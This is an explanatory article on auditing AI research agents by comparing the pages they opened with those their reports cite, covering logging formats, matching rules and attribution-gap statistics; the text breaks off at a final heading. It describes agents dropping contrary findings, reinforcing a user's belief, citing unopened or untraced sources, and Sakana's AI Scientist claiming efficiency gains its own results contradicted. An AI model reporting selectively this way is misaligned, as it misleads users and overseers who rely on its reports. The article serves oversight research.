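# Comparing the evidence a research agent gathered with the evidence it reported

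## What is compared, and why accurate citations are not enough

A research agent is a language model that answers a question by searching the web, opening documents over many steps and writing a report with citations. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell one, and developers can build their own from a general-purpose model and a search tool. The harness, which is the software around the model, carries out its searches and can keep an ordered record called the trajectory: the queries, the results, the pages the agent opened, its notes and the finished text. A person or another model (the auditor) can compare the trajectory with the report to find out which pages the agent read but left out, and whether any of them counted against its conclusion.

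### From question to report

The user sees only part of a run. According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user asks a question, can edit a proposed plan, and receives a report with citations, a list of sources used, and an activity history.

A research agent does most of its work with two tools, search and fetch. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, model a run with these two tools and a command to stop. The search tool takes a query and returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet of a few lines. The fetch tool takes an address and returns the content of the page. The agent alternates between the two to build a pool of evidence, then writes its report from that pool. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also separates search from fetch in its own search product. The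 distinction matters here because an agent that has read only a snippet has seen very little of the page, and usually not the table on which a study's result depends.

The agent's working state comes between the pool and the report. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes the run as a chain of states. At each step the agent plans, searches, reads, analyses or synthesises. Searching and reading bring in outside evidence, while the other three actions produce internal material such as plans and interim summaries. Every step updates the state, and the agent writes the report from the last one. So a finding from a page the agent opened early on can be gone from its working material by the time it writes the report.

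Some systems condense evidence by design. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans the work and hands parts of the question to subagents. Each subagent searches on its own, filters what it finds and sends back a condensed version. The lead agent then decides whether to look further. Once it has enough, a separate citation agent uses the documents and the report to work out where the citations belong. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which traces mistakes in reports to the stage that caused them, lists what the writer may draw on: a plan, a one-page note from each researcher subagent, and a numbered register of verified addresses. In a system like that, a subagent can leave a contrary result out of its note before the model that writes the conclusion can weigh it. A page can also shape the text and still go uncited if the citation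 agent fails to connect the two.

### Returned, opened and cited

A source is *returned* if it appears in the search results, *opened* if the harness fetched it and showed its text to the model, and *cited* if the report refers to it. These sets often don't nest, because some cited sources were never opened or some opened sources were never returned.

Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, had two agents each compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses 18 times, and logged the stages separately. The agent built on an OpenAI model issued 247 queries, received 1,777 source records, opened pages and searched inside them, and produced 313 citations. The agent built on an Anthropic model issued 203 queries, received 1,890 records and produced 961 citations without opening any pages, although it had a fetch tool in every run. One address can account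 for several records or citations. The Anthropic-based agent cited about 35 sources per report from search results alone. An auditor looking for pages that it opened but left out of its reports would find none, but only because it opened none, so the result would not show whether it had left out evidence.

The labels in a log can also be misleading. OpenAI's guide to its web search tool treats searching, opening a page, and finding text within a page as separate actions. But it describes the "sources" field first as all the addresses retrieved during a search, and then as the complete list of addresses the model consulted. The guide says this list is often longer than the list of citations. An auditor who mistakes it for a list of opened pages may accuse the agent of failing to report pages that it never read.

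In an invented example, a user who believes that a four-day week raises output asks an agent whether it does. The agent's searches return 60 distinct addresses, and it opens 24 of them. Its report cites 12 sources: 10 that it opened, 1 that it saw only as an excerpt in the search results, and 1 that appears nowhere in the log.

| Where the source stands | Number | What that means |
|---|---|---|
| Returned, neither opened nor cited | 35 | The agent saw at most a title and a snippet. |
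| Opened and cited | 10 | The agent had the text and points the reader to it. The report may still omit some of what the page found. |
| Opened, not cited | 14 | The agent had the text, and the citations give the reader no sign of it. |
| Returned and cited, not opened | 1 | The citation rests on an excerpt. |
| Cited, absent from the log | 1 | The log is incomplete, or the agent supplied the address from memory or made it up. |

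The agent opened 24 pages and cited 10 of them, so 14 opened pages went uncited. Subtracting all 12 citations from 24 gives 12, which is too low because two of the citations point to pages the agent never opened. The error is small here, but it would be very large for an agent that cites mostly from snippets.

One of the two odd citations relies on a snippet, which Yu and colleagues count as an error in search tasks and call "surface-level skimming". The other is missing from the log, so its source may not exist. But to find what the agent read and then failed to report, the auditor has to look at the fourteen sources it opened but did not cite. The 35 addresses the agent never opened may also hold contrary evidence, but failing to open them is a different fault with different remedies.

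### How a report can mislead with every citation in order

Most checking of research agents starts from the citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), for example, extracts the citations from reports by 14 models and tests whether each link works, whether the page is on the topic, and whether the facts are accurate. The links mostly worked and led to relevant pages, while factual accuracy was the weakest of the three for every provider. These tests cover only cited pages, so they cannot detect a problem with how an agent handled a page it did not cite.

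Two versions of the four-day-week run could produce the same report, word for word, with every citation accurate (leaving aside the two odd ones). In the first version, the fourteen uncited pages are mostly news coverage of trials the report already cites, so the user gets a fair summary of what the agent read. In the second, most of those pages describe separate trials in which output fell, so the report misleads the user, who couldn't discover this from the report alone. A citation audit must give both reports the same mark because its inputs are identical.

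A stance score puts a rough size on the difference. This is a number from -1 to 1 for how far a document opposes or supports a claim, here the claim that a four-day week raises output. Say that the ten pages the agent both opened and cited average +0.6. If the fourteen uncited pages average +0.5, then the average over everything the agent read is

(10 × 0.6 + 14 × 0.5) / 24 ≈ 0.54,

which is close to what the reader sees. If the fourteen average -0.5, it is

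(10 × 0.6 − 14 × 0.5) / 24 ≈ −0.04,

which is no support at all. An average like this is crude, since it gives a blog post the same weight as a large trial. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, who score documents on the same scale, treat equal weighting as a convention of their benchmark and allow for weights by quality. Still, the gap between 0.54 and -0.04 is too wide to blame on the weighting alone.

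The same point comes out of the definitions that Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose for auditing research agents. One of their measures, provenance soundness, takes every pair of a claim and a source that the claim cites, and gives the share of pairs in which the source really supports the claim. Another, contradiction transparency, is a ratio:

CTran = |D| / |K|

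Here K is the set of pairs of sources that contradict each other on the same subject, and D is the subset of K that the system detects and reports. Soundness is computed only over cited pairs, while K covers all the sources the agent retrieved, whether or not it cited them. A report can therefore score a perfect 1 for soundness and 0 for transparency. The second version of the four-day-week run would get those scores if its report mentioned none of the conflicts between the trials.

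Something similar happened with The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that runs machine-learning experiments and writes them up, rather than reading web pages. Rasheed and colleagues recount an independent evaluation in which one task was to make training more efficient while maintaining accuracy. The experiments raised accuracy, but they also increased computing operations by 23% and running time by 18%. The manuscript nevertheless claimed improved training efficiency, with accuracy as the main evidence. Nothing in this account suggests that the accuracy figures were false, but the system's own results contradicted the headline claim. The evaluators spent hours in code and logs reconstructing what had gone wrong.

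Xiao and colleagues make a parallel argument about an earlier stage of the run. A supporting document found early can lead an agent to issue similar queries, open more supporting results and stop before it meets any counterevidence. Citation support, factual correctness and usefulness may all look satisfactory even though the evidence gathered is one-sided. To show that the agent missed counterevidence, an auditor needs some independent idea of what was there to find. The auditor's job is easier when the agent opened the contrary page, because the trajectory then contains the text, provided the harness kept it.

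The four-day-week case includes the user's belief because an agent may reinforce it. Sharma and Suchdev cite earlier work in which answer engines often reinforced a preferred position when the question implied one. A user who already thinks that a shorter week raises output is also the least likely to look for the missing trials.

### Three questions about a gap

"The agent left something out" can mean three different things, and an auditor needs to keep them apart:

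1. Did the agent leave out a source?
2. Did it leave out the source's finding?
3. Did leaving the finding out change the conclusion?

A source-level comparison, which matches two lists of addresses, answers the first question and takes little effort. The second question needs a content-level comparison, in which the auditor reads the opened pages and checks whether their findings appear in the report. Strictly, an omission is a relevant finding that appears in an opened document but not in the report, whether or not the report cites that document.

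A report can leave out a source but include its finding, or cite a source but leave out one of its findings. Suppose the agent opens a newspaper article about a trial and the trial's own paper, and cites only the paper. The report omits the article but includes its finding, which is good practice. But suppose the agent cites a trial for its result that output per hour rose, and omits the same trial's result that total output fell because people worked fewer hours. Comparing lists of sources would reveal no problem, yet the agent has dropped the result that mattered most to the question. Citation records may not help much here, because for one of the two agents that Sharma and Suchdev studied, they gave only the address of each cited document and didn't identify the passage that supported a sentence.

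The third question requires judgement, because the auditor has to weigh the omitted finding against everything else the agent had, and two careful auditors may disagree. If the finding comes from a survey of a dozen people at one firm, and the report rests on several large trials, restoring it would probably change a sentence at most. If the report rests on a single trial and the omitted page is a correction to that trial, the conclusion no longer holds. Whether the agent itself would have written something different with the finding in front of it is a separate question, which requires a second run with something changed. Xiao and colleagues make a similar distinction in their own setting between estimating what a set of documents supports and measuring the effect of a change in the agent's search, which requires an intervention.

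The comparison also depends heavily on how the question is interpreted. In the Microsoft and Alphabet runs, some prompts asked for special attention to long-term growth. Four reports from the OpenAI-based agent ranked Microsoft higher on growth after allowing for risk or predictability, while two from the Anthropic-based agent ranked Alphabet higher because it was growing faster. The prompt did not specify the criterion, and Sharma and Suchdev treat both readings as reasonable. The word "output" is similarly ambiguous. An agent that takes it to mean output per hour will set aside pages about total weekly output as irrelevant, and an auditor who takes it to mean total output will see suppression in the same log.

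An agent usually has good reasons for leaving out most of the pages it opens but does not cite. They may repeat a source it has already used, be out of date, or cover staff morale when the question was about output. Some have no usable content. Yu and colleagues list dead links, anti-robot barriers and media that the tool cannot process among the ordinary failures of fetching, and a carelessly kept log may count such attempts as opened pages. People who write literature reviews also discard much of what they read, and a report that cited all 24 pages would probably be worse. An auditor knows from the figure of fourteen how many pages to inspect, but cannot judge from it whether the agent did anything wrong, because an agent with two uncited pages may have hidden more than an agent with forty.

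## What the log must record

To find out why the agent did not cite fourteen pages it opened in the four-day-week run, an auditor has to reconstruct what was in the model's context at each step. A list of the URLs it opened is not enough. The log has to cover the whole run, from the first query to the delivered report, and each missing field makes some part of the comparison impossible.

### Searches and fetches

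The log should start with the exact text of every query. Without it, an auditor can still match opened pages against cited pages, but can't tell whether the agent's searches favored one answer. A search for "benefits of a four-day week" tends to return different pages from a search for "four-day week trial output".

Next comes the full list of results for each query, in order and with snippets, including the results the agent did not open. If the harness keeps only the opened ones, the auditor can't distinguish a contrary trial that the agent passed over from one that the search engine never returned. (A harness that picks results at random should also log the probability of each pick, which helps in estimating what the unopened pages held.)

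*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a research assistant that keeps such a list. Scientific groups run it on their own machines, over their own collections of papers. For a long report, it retrieves about 100 candidates, screens their abstracts, and reads 25 to 30 papers in full. Wrongly keeping a paper wastes one reading, but if the assistant wrongly discards one, the user can't tell from the report that the collection ever held it. The assistant therefore logs every discarded candidate with the reason for discarding it.

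For each fetch, the harness should record the time, the address requested, the final address after any redirects, and whether the fetch succeeded. The time is needed because pages change, and an agent can't be blamed for ignoring a correction that appeared after it fetched the page. Without the final address, a redirect can make one source look like two, with one page that the agent opened but never cited and one citation with no matching fetch.

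The log needs more detail than a success-or-failure flag. The reading agent in Munin returns separate codes for a paper it read without finding the answer, a paper it could not parse, a reference that matched several papers, a paper outside the user's selected part of the collection, and a paper it could not obtain. Only the first code gives information about the evidence. An auditor who sees only "no answer" might conclude that a study contained nothing relevant when the software couldn't read the scanned document.

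An identifier can lead to a real but wrong paper. Fischer and colleagues consider this worse than an identifier that leads nowhere, because the agent then quotes the wrong paper accurately and automatic checks don't catch the mistake. A person would spot it from the title, so the log should record the title of each document the agent retrieves as well as its address.

The harness should also store a copy of the page, so that the auditor can read what it contained when the agent fetched it. If the harness can't store a copy, it should store a hash, which is a short string computed from the page's contents that changes if the contents change. The auditor can then fetch the page again and use the hash to check whether it is the same, but if it has changed, the auditor can't make the content-level comparison. The harness should compute the hash from the extracted text, because a new advertisement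 would change the hash of the full page.

### Fetched does not mean shown to the model

When an agent fetches a page, the harness may not pass all of it to the model. It may extract the text and lose the tables, cut the text off at a fixed length, pass on only the passages that match a query, or hand the page to a different model. The log therefore has to identify the exact portion that went into the model's input, for example by its start and end positions in the stored copy. Otherwise the auditor will blame the agent for leaving out findings it never received.

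In one mode, Munin deliberately limits what its main model sees. A reading agent extracts a table of values from a paper and gives the main model a reference to the data plus five preview rows. This prevents the main model from miscopying the other values, but if row 40 contains a contrary value, the main model can't report it. An auditor who knew only that the system had read the paper would wrongly blame the main model for the omission.

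Here is a possible record for one of the fourteen uncited pages in the invented four-day-week run, this time with the work split between a lead agent and subagents.

| Field | Sample value |
|---|---|
| Run and step | Run 7, step 31 |
| Written by | Harness |
| Requested by | Subagent 2 |
| Query and rank | "four-day week trial output", result 6 |
| Address requested | Short link from the search results |
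| Final address | Article page on the publisher's site |
| Title received | Title of the trial's paper |
| Time and outcome | 3 September 2026, 14:02:11 UTC; text extracted |
| Stored copy | 41,200 characters, with hash |
| Portion shown | Characters 1 to 20,000, to subagent 2 at step 32 |
| Passed on | Note of 90 words, to the lead agent at step 35 |
| Removed from context | Lead agent's copy of the note, at step 58, replaced by a summary |
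| Cited in report | No |

Suppose the paper reports a fall in total output. If that result starts at character 27,500, the length limit cut it off before any model could read it. If it starts at character 12,000, subagent 2 received it, and the auditor should check whether the 90-word note includes it. If the note does, the summary at step 58 may have left it out. If the summary also includes it, the lead agent had the result when it wrote the report. If the log records only "opened, not cited", the auditor can't tell which of these four cases occurred.

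### Summaries, shortened contexts and drafts

The log needs separate entries for a summarising subagent's input and output because the subagent is often the only model that reads the page. In Munin, a paper can be 15,000 to 35,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the main model receives only a compact result from the subagent. If the harness logs only the main model's conversation, the auditor can see the request and the result but not the text in between, and can't tell whether the subagent missed a finding or noticed it and left it out.

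Many logs leave out the step in which an agent summarises a source, but summaries can lose a lot of information. Fischer and colleagues first built a reading agent that summarised a paper and then reasoned from the summary. When they replaced it with one that answers from the full text in a single step, the share of correct answers rose from 0.497 to 0.864. The gap is large, but the summary may not account for all of it, and the figures are for answering questions rather than writing reports. The newer agent must also quote the sentence that supports its answer. It still misread the quoted sentence in about 9% of its positive answers, so a log should keep the quotation alongside the subagent's interpretation of it.

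The structure of the notes also affects what an auditor can do with them. Each note in Munin has fixed fields for the claim, the value, the unit, the supporting quotation, the reference and the sub-question it answers. The software can then group the notes on one sub-question and flag values that disagree, without using a model. With free-text notes, the system might never compare two conflicting results, because it writes its report section by section.

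A long run can also outgrow the model's context, which is the text it can take in at one time. The harness then deletes older text or replaces it with a summary. The log must record the text before and after each such change. Otherwise the auditor will assume that a finding the model read at step 32 was still available at step 90. A finding missing from the report is an omission either way, but losing a result is different from leaving it out while it is still in context.

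The log must also include drafts, for the same reason. Suppose a first draft mentions the fall in total output and the final version does not. The agent must have registered the finding, so the auditor should look at the step that removed it. Without drafts in the log, the auditor can't distinguish this case from one in which the finding never reached the writing stage.

The last item the log must record is the report as the user received it, with each citation attached to the sentence it supports. A list of cited addresses alone would let a reader compare only the sources, not the claims drawn from them.

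### Who writes the log

The harness is the best source for most of these fields because it carries out the tool calls and can record them whether or not the model mentions them. Munin uses such records to flag any cited paper that does not appear in its tools' results. This check would be useless if the model supplied the list of results itself.

When the model's provider hosts the search tool, searches and fetches run on the provider's servers, and the developer's harness can log only what the provider returns. Some providers trim this output, and the field names can be ambiguous, as with OpenAI's "sources" field. The provider's log is still independent of the model's own account, but the developer usually can't check that it is complete.

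The agent also writes about its own work in plans, notes and sometimes a closing section on method. An auditor should keep this material because it may contain the only stated reason for not using a page. But self-written accounts are often unreliable, so they are a poor substitute for a record of what the agent did. Every entry should therefore name its author, as the sample record does, and entries reconstructed after the run should be labeled as reconstructions.

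### What OpenTelemetry captures

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for the records software keeps of its own operation. Its conventions for generative AI are the obvious candidate for a shared log format. They describe a run as a set of spans, each a timed record of one operation, with named attributes. According to Greptime (2026), a vendor's blog, version 1.40 added the span for retrieval and version 1.41 added the one for whole workflows.

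The conventions are still changing. In June 2026 the project moved them to their own repository, and according to OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved*, it no longer maintains the old page. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the new repository had the status "Development" and no official release as of 21 August 2026. The conventions now also cover memory and planning operations. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, whose product exports records in this format.

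A developer who switches on every option records much of what an auditor needs. Before the move, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defined attributes for the query text, the retrieved documents (each with at least an identifier and a relevance score), the arguments and result of each tool call, and the messages sent to the model, in order. The messages are the most useful of these because a complete copy of each input shows which part of a page the model received, and an auditor could compare successive inputs to find where the context was shortened.

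But all of these attributes are opt-in. By default, the software should not record instructions, inputs or outputs, so the log contains timings, model names, token counts and tool names, but not the queries or pages. Even with recording switched on, the software may truncate messages. A developer can also install a routine that alters messages before the software records them, for example to remove personal data, and OpenTelemetry directs the software to store the altered version. An auditor who finds text missing from the log could then wrongly conclude that the model never saw it.

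OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the attribute list that remains on the project's main site, has no specific fields for a page's hash, its final address after redirects, the portion shown to the model, any shortening of the context, or the link between a citation and a document. Developers can add their own attributes, but this makes the vocabulary less consistent across logs. OpenTelemetry designed the format for monitoring software, and neither its documents nor Wang's article reports a test of whether an auditor could use it to find an omission.

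### Two proposals for auditable research

In *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) argue that even a complete list of calls does not identify a claim or connect it to its evidence. They propose adding a layer of records, called an observability profile, to formats like OpenTelemetry's. The profile treats every draft, table, dataset and claim as an object with its own identifier and either a hash of its contents or a reference to them. Further records state which object came from which, who or what evaluated it, and what the system kept or discarded. An "evidence binding" connects a claim to a source and gives the place in the source, the value the agent took from it, and whether the evidence supports or weakens the claim.

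In one example, a draft reports 87.4 where the experiment's table has 84.7. The log contains the claim, the table, both values and the version of the checker that compared them, so a reviewer can find the mismatch without reading thousands of calls.

This works better for catching errors in a report's claims than for catching omissions. Yin and colleagues list "What was discarded?" among their audit questions and want the log to record rejections so that negative results don't disappear. But an agent can ignore a page without formally rejecting it, which leaves no rejection to log. Their rules require every final claim to have evidence, a failed check or an explicit "unsupported" label, but they don't require an account of evidence that no claim uses. A web research harness could fill this gap by registering every opened page as an object and listing those that no final claim refers to.

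The profile is only a proposal so far. Yin and colleagues suggest giving reviewers the same manuscripts with and without these records and measuring how quickly the reviewers find unsupported claims, but they report no such trial.

Under Rasheed and colleagues' Auditable Autonomous Research standard, from February 2026, an agent is auditable if independent reviewers can check its claims with far less effort than it took to produce them, using only its output, the sources it cites, and a graph that links sources to reasoning steps and reasoning steps to claims. A good record should make four things measurable. Provenance coverage is the share of claims that a reviewer can trace all the way back to sources. Provenance soundness is whether citations support their claims. Contradiction transparency is whether the report discloses conflicts between retrieved sources. Audit effort is the average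 time in minutes that an expert needs to verify a claim, over a sample of claims.

Contradiction transparency is the measure that bears most directly on omissions, and it depends heavily on the log. Suppose ten cited pages report a rise in output and twelve uncited pages report a fall. Each of the ten conflicts with each of the twelve, which makes 120 contradictory pairs. A report that mentions one of the twelve and notes that it disagrees with the ten has disclosed 10 of the 120 pairs, so it scores about 0.08. If the harness stored only the cited pages, the auditor would find no contradictions, and the score would be undefined (0 divided by 0).

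Excerpts cause a similar problem. The proposed graph records an identifier, an address, a timestamp and an excerpt for each source. If the agent chooses the excerpt, it can leave out the contrary passage, and the auditor's count of conflicts will be too low. Under the definition of auditability, reviewers can read the cited sources, but they may have only the excerpt for an uncited one.

Rasheed and colleagues calculate scores for an invented question with four sources and three claims. A system that goes directly from sources to claims gets 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for transparency, while one that records its reasoning gets 1 on all three. These scores illustrate the arithmetic and were not measured on a running agent. Neither the standard nor the observability profile has been tested yet.

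They also reject the view that ordinary timestamped logs are sufficient, because you can't tell from a log of actions and outputs why the agent drew its conclusion. This seems only half right for the comparison described here. A log with the full text of every model input is enough to establish that a finding reached the writing model but not the report, even if checking takes an auditor hours. It isn't enough to establish why the finding was left out, but the model also writes the reasoning steps in the proposed graph, so they have the same weakness as any account an agent writes of itself.

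### Keeping copies of what the agent read

OpenTelemetry gives three reasons for not recording content by default: storage cost, legal requirements, and the need to control who can see user data. Cost is the weakest reason for a research agent that reads text. At about four bytes per token, a paper of the length Munin handles takes 60 to 140 kilobytes, so 25 to 30 papers per report take 1.5 to 4.2 megabytes, and a thousand reports take a few gigabytes. Scanned documents and images take more space. Complete copies of every model input also take more, because each input repeats most of the previous one, but the harness can avoid this repetition by storing each passage once and referring to it by its hash.

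Privacy is a harder problem because the log will contain the user's question, which may be about an illness or a planned takeover, and the opened pages may include internal files. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only references in the log, though in the version before the move it had not yet defined a common format for those references. Yin and colleagues add that redaction may remove access to the content but must leave the event visible. An auditor can then tell a withheld page from one that was never there.

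The copyright risk of keeping copies depends largely on who can see them. Fischer and colleagues note that a research group's collection includes licensed articles with limits on redistribution. Munin shares its stored summaries among all its users, which is safe only because everyone has access to the whole collection. If groups had separate access rights, Munin could give a group summaries of papers the group had no right to read. An audit archive has the same problem, and whether an operator may keep even private copies depends on the licence and the country. An operator who can't share copies with an outside auditor could let the auditor inspect them on the operator's own system, or could release hashes, positions and short quotations, though the quotations are a weak substitute because someone has to choose them.

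An operator with limited storage should keep the text that any model received from any page, cited or not, for as long as people are likely to rely on the report, and reduce it to hashes only after that. Yin and colleagues suggest something like keeping full records for selected claims and only identifiers and hashes for the rest. For finding omissions, this prioritizes the wrong pages, because readers can already find the cited pages, while the uncited pages, one of which may hold the missing trial, would get the thinnest records.

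## Matching the sources opened with the sources cited

With a good log, a short program can do most of the source-level comparison. It identifies the documents at the addresses the agent opened and the addresses the report cites, then sorts those documents into groups. Most errors arise because one document can have several addresses.

### The procedure

1. Collect the addresses. From the log, take every search result and every fetch, with the outcome of each fetch. From the report, take every link, and trace each numbered reference to its address. If the report names a trial without linking to it, a person or a model has to find the matching entry in the log, or the trial will wrongly count as uncited.
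2. Follow redirects. Replace each address with the one it finally led to during the run. A fresh check may give a different answer, because links change.
3. Strip whatever doesn't identify the page. This includes tracking parameters (codes at the end of an address that tell a site where a visitor came from), trailing slashes, and markers for a position within the page.
4. Merge copies of one work. A trial may exist as a preprint, a journal page and a PDF. A shared identifier settles the easy cases. A preprint and its journal version usually have different identifiers, so the program also has to compare titles and authors.
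5. Drop failed loads. A work counts as opened if at least one copy of it loaded with readable text.
6. Sort the works by whether the agent opened them, saw them in search results, or cited them.

Even the first step, identifying which pages an agent opened, can produce a large undercount. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) checked how often seven systems opened the pages they cited. For the two OpenAI models, the log listed some page openings as separate actions, but many more appeared only inside the results of other calls. Counting only the listed actions would have missed about three quarters of the openings.

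An auditor can also overcount the sources an agent opened. *How ChatGPT Deep Research reads your site* describes sessions of OpenAI's research agent that Konitzny recorded in June 2026. Konitzny works for Peec, which sells analytics to companies that want AI systems to cite their websites. In these sessions, each opening returned only about 5,000 to 6,000 characters, and the agent often reopened the same page to read further down, so one long page could account for several openings. When a site's rules blocked the agent, the log still showed an opening, but with zero lines of text.

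The fifth step has to match works, not web addresses. Suppose the agent tries a trial's journal page, hits a paywall, reads the preprint instead, and then cites the journal page because it is the official version. The agent read and cited the trial, but an auditor who matches addresses would record one uncited preprint and one citation to a page the agent couldn't open.

Let O be the set of works the agent opened, R the set of works that appeared in its search results, and C the set of works the report cites. The log for the invented four-day-week run lists 24 opened pages, 14 of them uncited. The auditor checks those 14 and finds that three failed to load and two are copies of trials that the report cites at other addresses. That leaves 24 − 3 − 2 = 19 distinct readable documents.

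| Group | Rule | Four-day-week run |
|---|---|---|
| Opened and cited | In O and C | 10 |
| Opened but uncited | In O, not in C | 9 |
| Cited from an excerpt only | In R and C, not in O | 1 |
| Cited without trace | In C, in neither O nor R | 1 |

The uncited share is the number of works in O but not in C, divided by the number in O. Here it is 9/19, or 47%. In the raw log it was 14/24, or 58%. The auditor therefore has nine documents to read instead of fourteen. The auditor should list the three failed pages separately, because the agent may have missed something important in them. Konitzny found that Deep Research did not mention such failures in its reports.

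### Merging too little or too much

Different matching rules give different counts for the same run. For the last row of this table, we assume that each of the ten cited documents is on a different website, that four of the nine uncited documents share a website with a cited one, and that the other five are each on their own website.

| Matching rule | Distinct items | Cited | Uncited | Share uncited |
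|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every readable page | 21 | 10 | 11 | 52% |
| Merge copies of one work | 19 | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| Merge everything on one website | 15 | 10 | 5 | 33% |

Merging too little does more damage when the agent opens one copy of a source and cites another. Suppose the agent read two of its ten cited trials as preprints but cited their journal pages, which never came up in its searches. An auditor who merged nothing would count 8 trials opened and cited, 13 opened but uncited, and 3 cited without trace. The agent would wrongly appear to have hidden two trials and made up two citations.

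Merging two different trials is a worse mistake than leaving two copies of the same document separate, because one of the trials disappears from the list and nobody looks at it. An auditor who opens a second copy recognises it and loses a few minutes. In doubtful cases the program should keep documents apart and flag them as possible copies.

The auditor can count a preprint and its journal version as one work but should keep both texts for the content-level comparison, because the authors may have changed or removed a result before the journal published it. A correction notice should count as a separate work, even if it has the same title as the paper it corrects, and so should a newspaper article about a trial.

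### The attribution gap in 2025 search answers

In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the sources opened with the sources cited in answers from LMArena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They were concerned that AI companies use publishers' work without credit or payment, so they counted missing credit rather than missing evidence. The 13,929 answers that remained after cleaning date from March and April 2025 and come from 11 models in three families: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar.

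These were mostly short answers to everyday requests, not research reports. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger collection from the same platform, in which answers averaged 168 words for factual lookups and 393 words for analysis requests.

Strauss and colleagues define the attribution gap as the number of relevant URLs the model visited minus the number it cited. They count every URL in the search log as both visited and relevant, assuming that the provider has already removed irrelevant ones. They did not check whether the model opened each page, so the gap may include pages it saw only as search results.

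Before subtracting, they removed two kinds of citation. A "hallucinated" citation is a number in the text, such as [13], with no matching source in the log. An "ungrounded" citation is an address that may well exist but isn't in the log. Keeping these citations would have made the gap look too small, as subtracting all 12 citations did in the four-day-week run.

By this measure, 61% of answers had a gap and 39% had none. The medians differed a great deal between families:

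| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Median pages in log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Answers without citations | 25% | 92% | 11% |

A gap of zero can mean either that the model cited every page in the log or that the log listed no pages, as happened for 15.6% of answers. Strauss and colleagues counted only references in the text, so their figures for Gemini leave out any citations it returned in a separate field.

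The models in the three families answered different mixes of questions at different lengths, so Strauss and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to make the comparison fairer. They chose a hurdle model, which suits data with many zeros and a long tail of larger values. One part estimates the chance that an answer has any gap. The other estimates how large the gap is when there is one. Multiplying the two gives the expected gap:

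E[gap] = P(gap > 0) × E[gap | gap > 0]

Both parts adjust for model family, topic and answer length, and the part that predicts the size of the gap also adjusts for the number of logged pages. For a typical current-affairs question with five logged pages and a 2,089-character answer, Sonar has a predicted 99.3% chance of a gap and an expected gap of 3.12 pages. The figures are 70.3% and 3.04 pages for Gemini, and 10.5% and 0.18 pages for GPT-4o.

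Sonar and Gemini have almost the same expected gap, but for different reasons. Dividing the expected gap by the chance of a gap shows that Gemini, when it leaves anything out, leaves out about 4.3 of the five pages. Sonar nearly always leaves something out, but only about 3.1 pages. Sonar's prediction is below its median gap of five because it normally has ten pages in its log, not five. (The paper's abstract says that Sonar cites three to four pages per question, while its table gives a median of five.)

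Judging agents by the gap will tend to make one that reads widely look worse than one that stops after two pages. In the model, among answers with a gap, each extra page in the log raised the expected number of uncited pages by about 13%. The gap was about 11% smaller for each doubling in answer length.

LMArena gives each question to two models, so Strauss and colleagues could also compare the two models' logs and citations for the same question. From this they estimated how many more citations a model gives for each additional page in its log. The estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.45, and both extremes were versions of Sonar. Versions from the same company differed far more than the company averages did, so a single figure for "Sonar" or "Gemini" is a poor guide to any particular product.

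Strauss and colleagues used a crude rule to find duplicate addresses: they removed all the parameters from each address, not only those used for tracking. On many sites a parameter identifies the page. Every YouTube video, for example, has the same address up to the question mark, so the rule would count five videos as one page. If an answer cited one of them, the other four would be left out of the gap. But the rule does not merge a preprint with its journal version, which makes the gap larger. Strauss and colleagues do not estimate the size of either error.

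### Why GPT-4o's gap is close to zero

Strauss and colleagues think that OpenAI trimmed GPT-4o's log, leaving out most uncited pages, which would explain why the model appeared to credit nearly everything it read. One reason is that 7% of GPT-4o's citations did not appear in the log. Missing pages would explain this, though the model could also have supplied those addresses from memory. Another reason is that ChatGPT's search feature showed far more visited pages in a few tests.

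The way OpenAI delivered the data offers a simple explanation. The models on LMArena were different from those behind ChatGPT's search. Miroyan and colleagues list them as versions of gpt-4o-search-preview, which developers used through an interface called Chat Completions. According to OpenAI, this interface returns the answer's text and a list of the addresses it cites. Agent Ecosystem Testing, an independent developer's project, found that the smaller version of the model returned neither a full list of the pages it had consulted nor a record of its searches. If the LMArena log was built from the list of cited addresses, the gap would be close to zero however many pages the model had read.

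The totals fit this explanation. Among the GPT-4o answers, 1,242 had no pages in the log and 1,309 had no citations. The two counts would likely be this close if the "log" was little more than a list of the citations.

This also casts doubt on Strauss and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o did not search at all for 24% of its answers, which they inferred from the log listing no pages. OpenAI says that its Chat Completions search models always search before they respond, so some of those answers probably followed a search that led to no citations. The developer's tests did record skipped searches for a simple fact in two runs out of three, but without a record of the calls it is hard to tell a skipped search from one that led to no citations.

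GPT-4o's figure of 0.18 is therefore better treated as missing data than as a good score. An auditor can look for the same signs in other logs: the number of pages listed matches the number cited in run after run, some citations are absent from the log, and answers without citations almost never list any pages. An agent that cited every page it opened would also show the first sign, so the auditor should compare the log with a separate record, such as one from the harness or the product's own display.

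Providers now offer fuller lists of sources. OpenAI's newer interface, Responses, can return a "sources" list. According to xAI's *Citations*, the interface to xAI's models returns by default a list of every source the agent encountered, separate from the citations in the text. But neither list replaces a record of what the agent fetched.

### Newer systems

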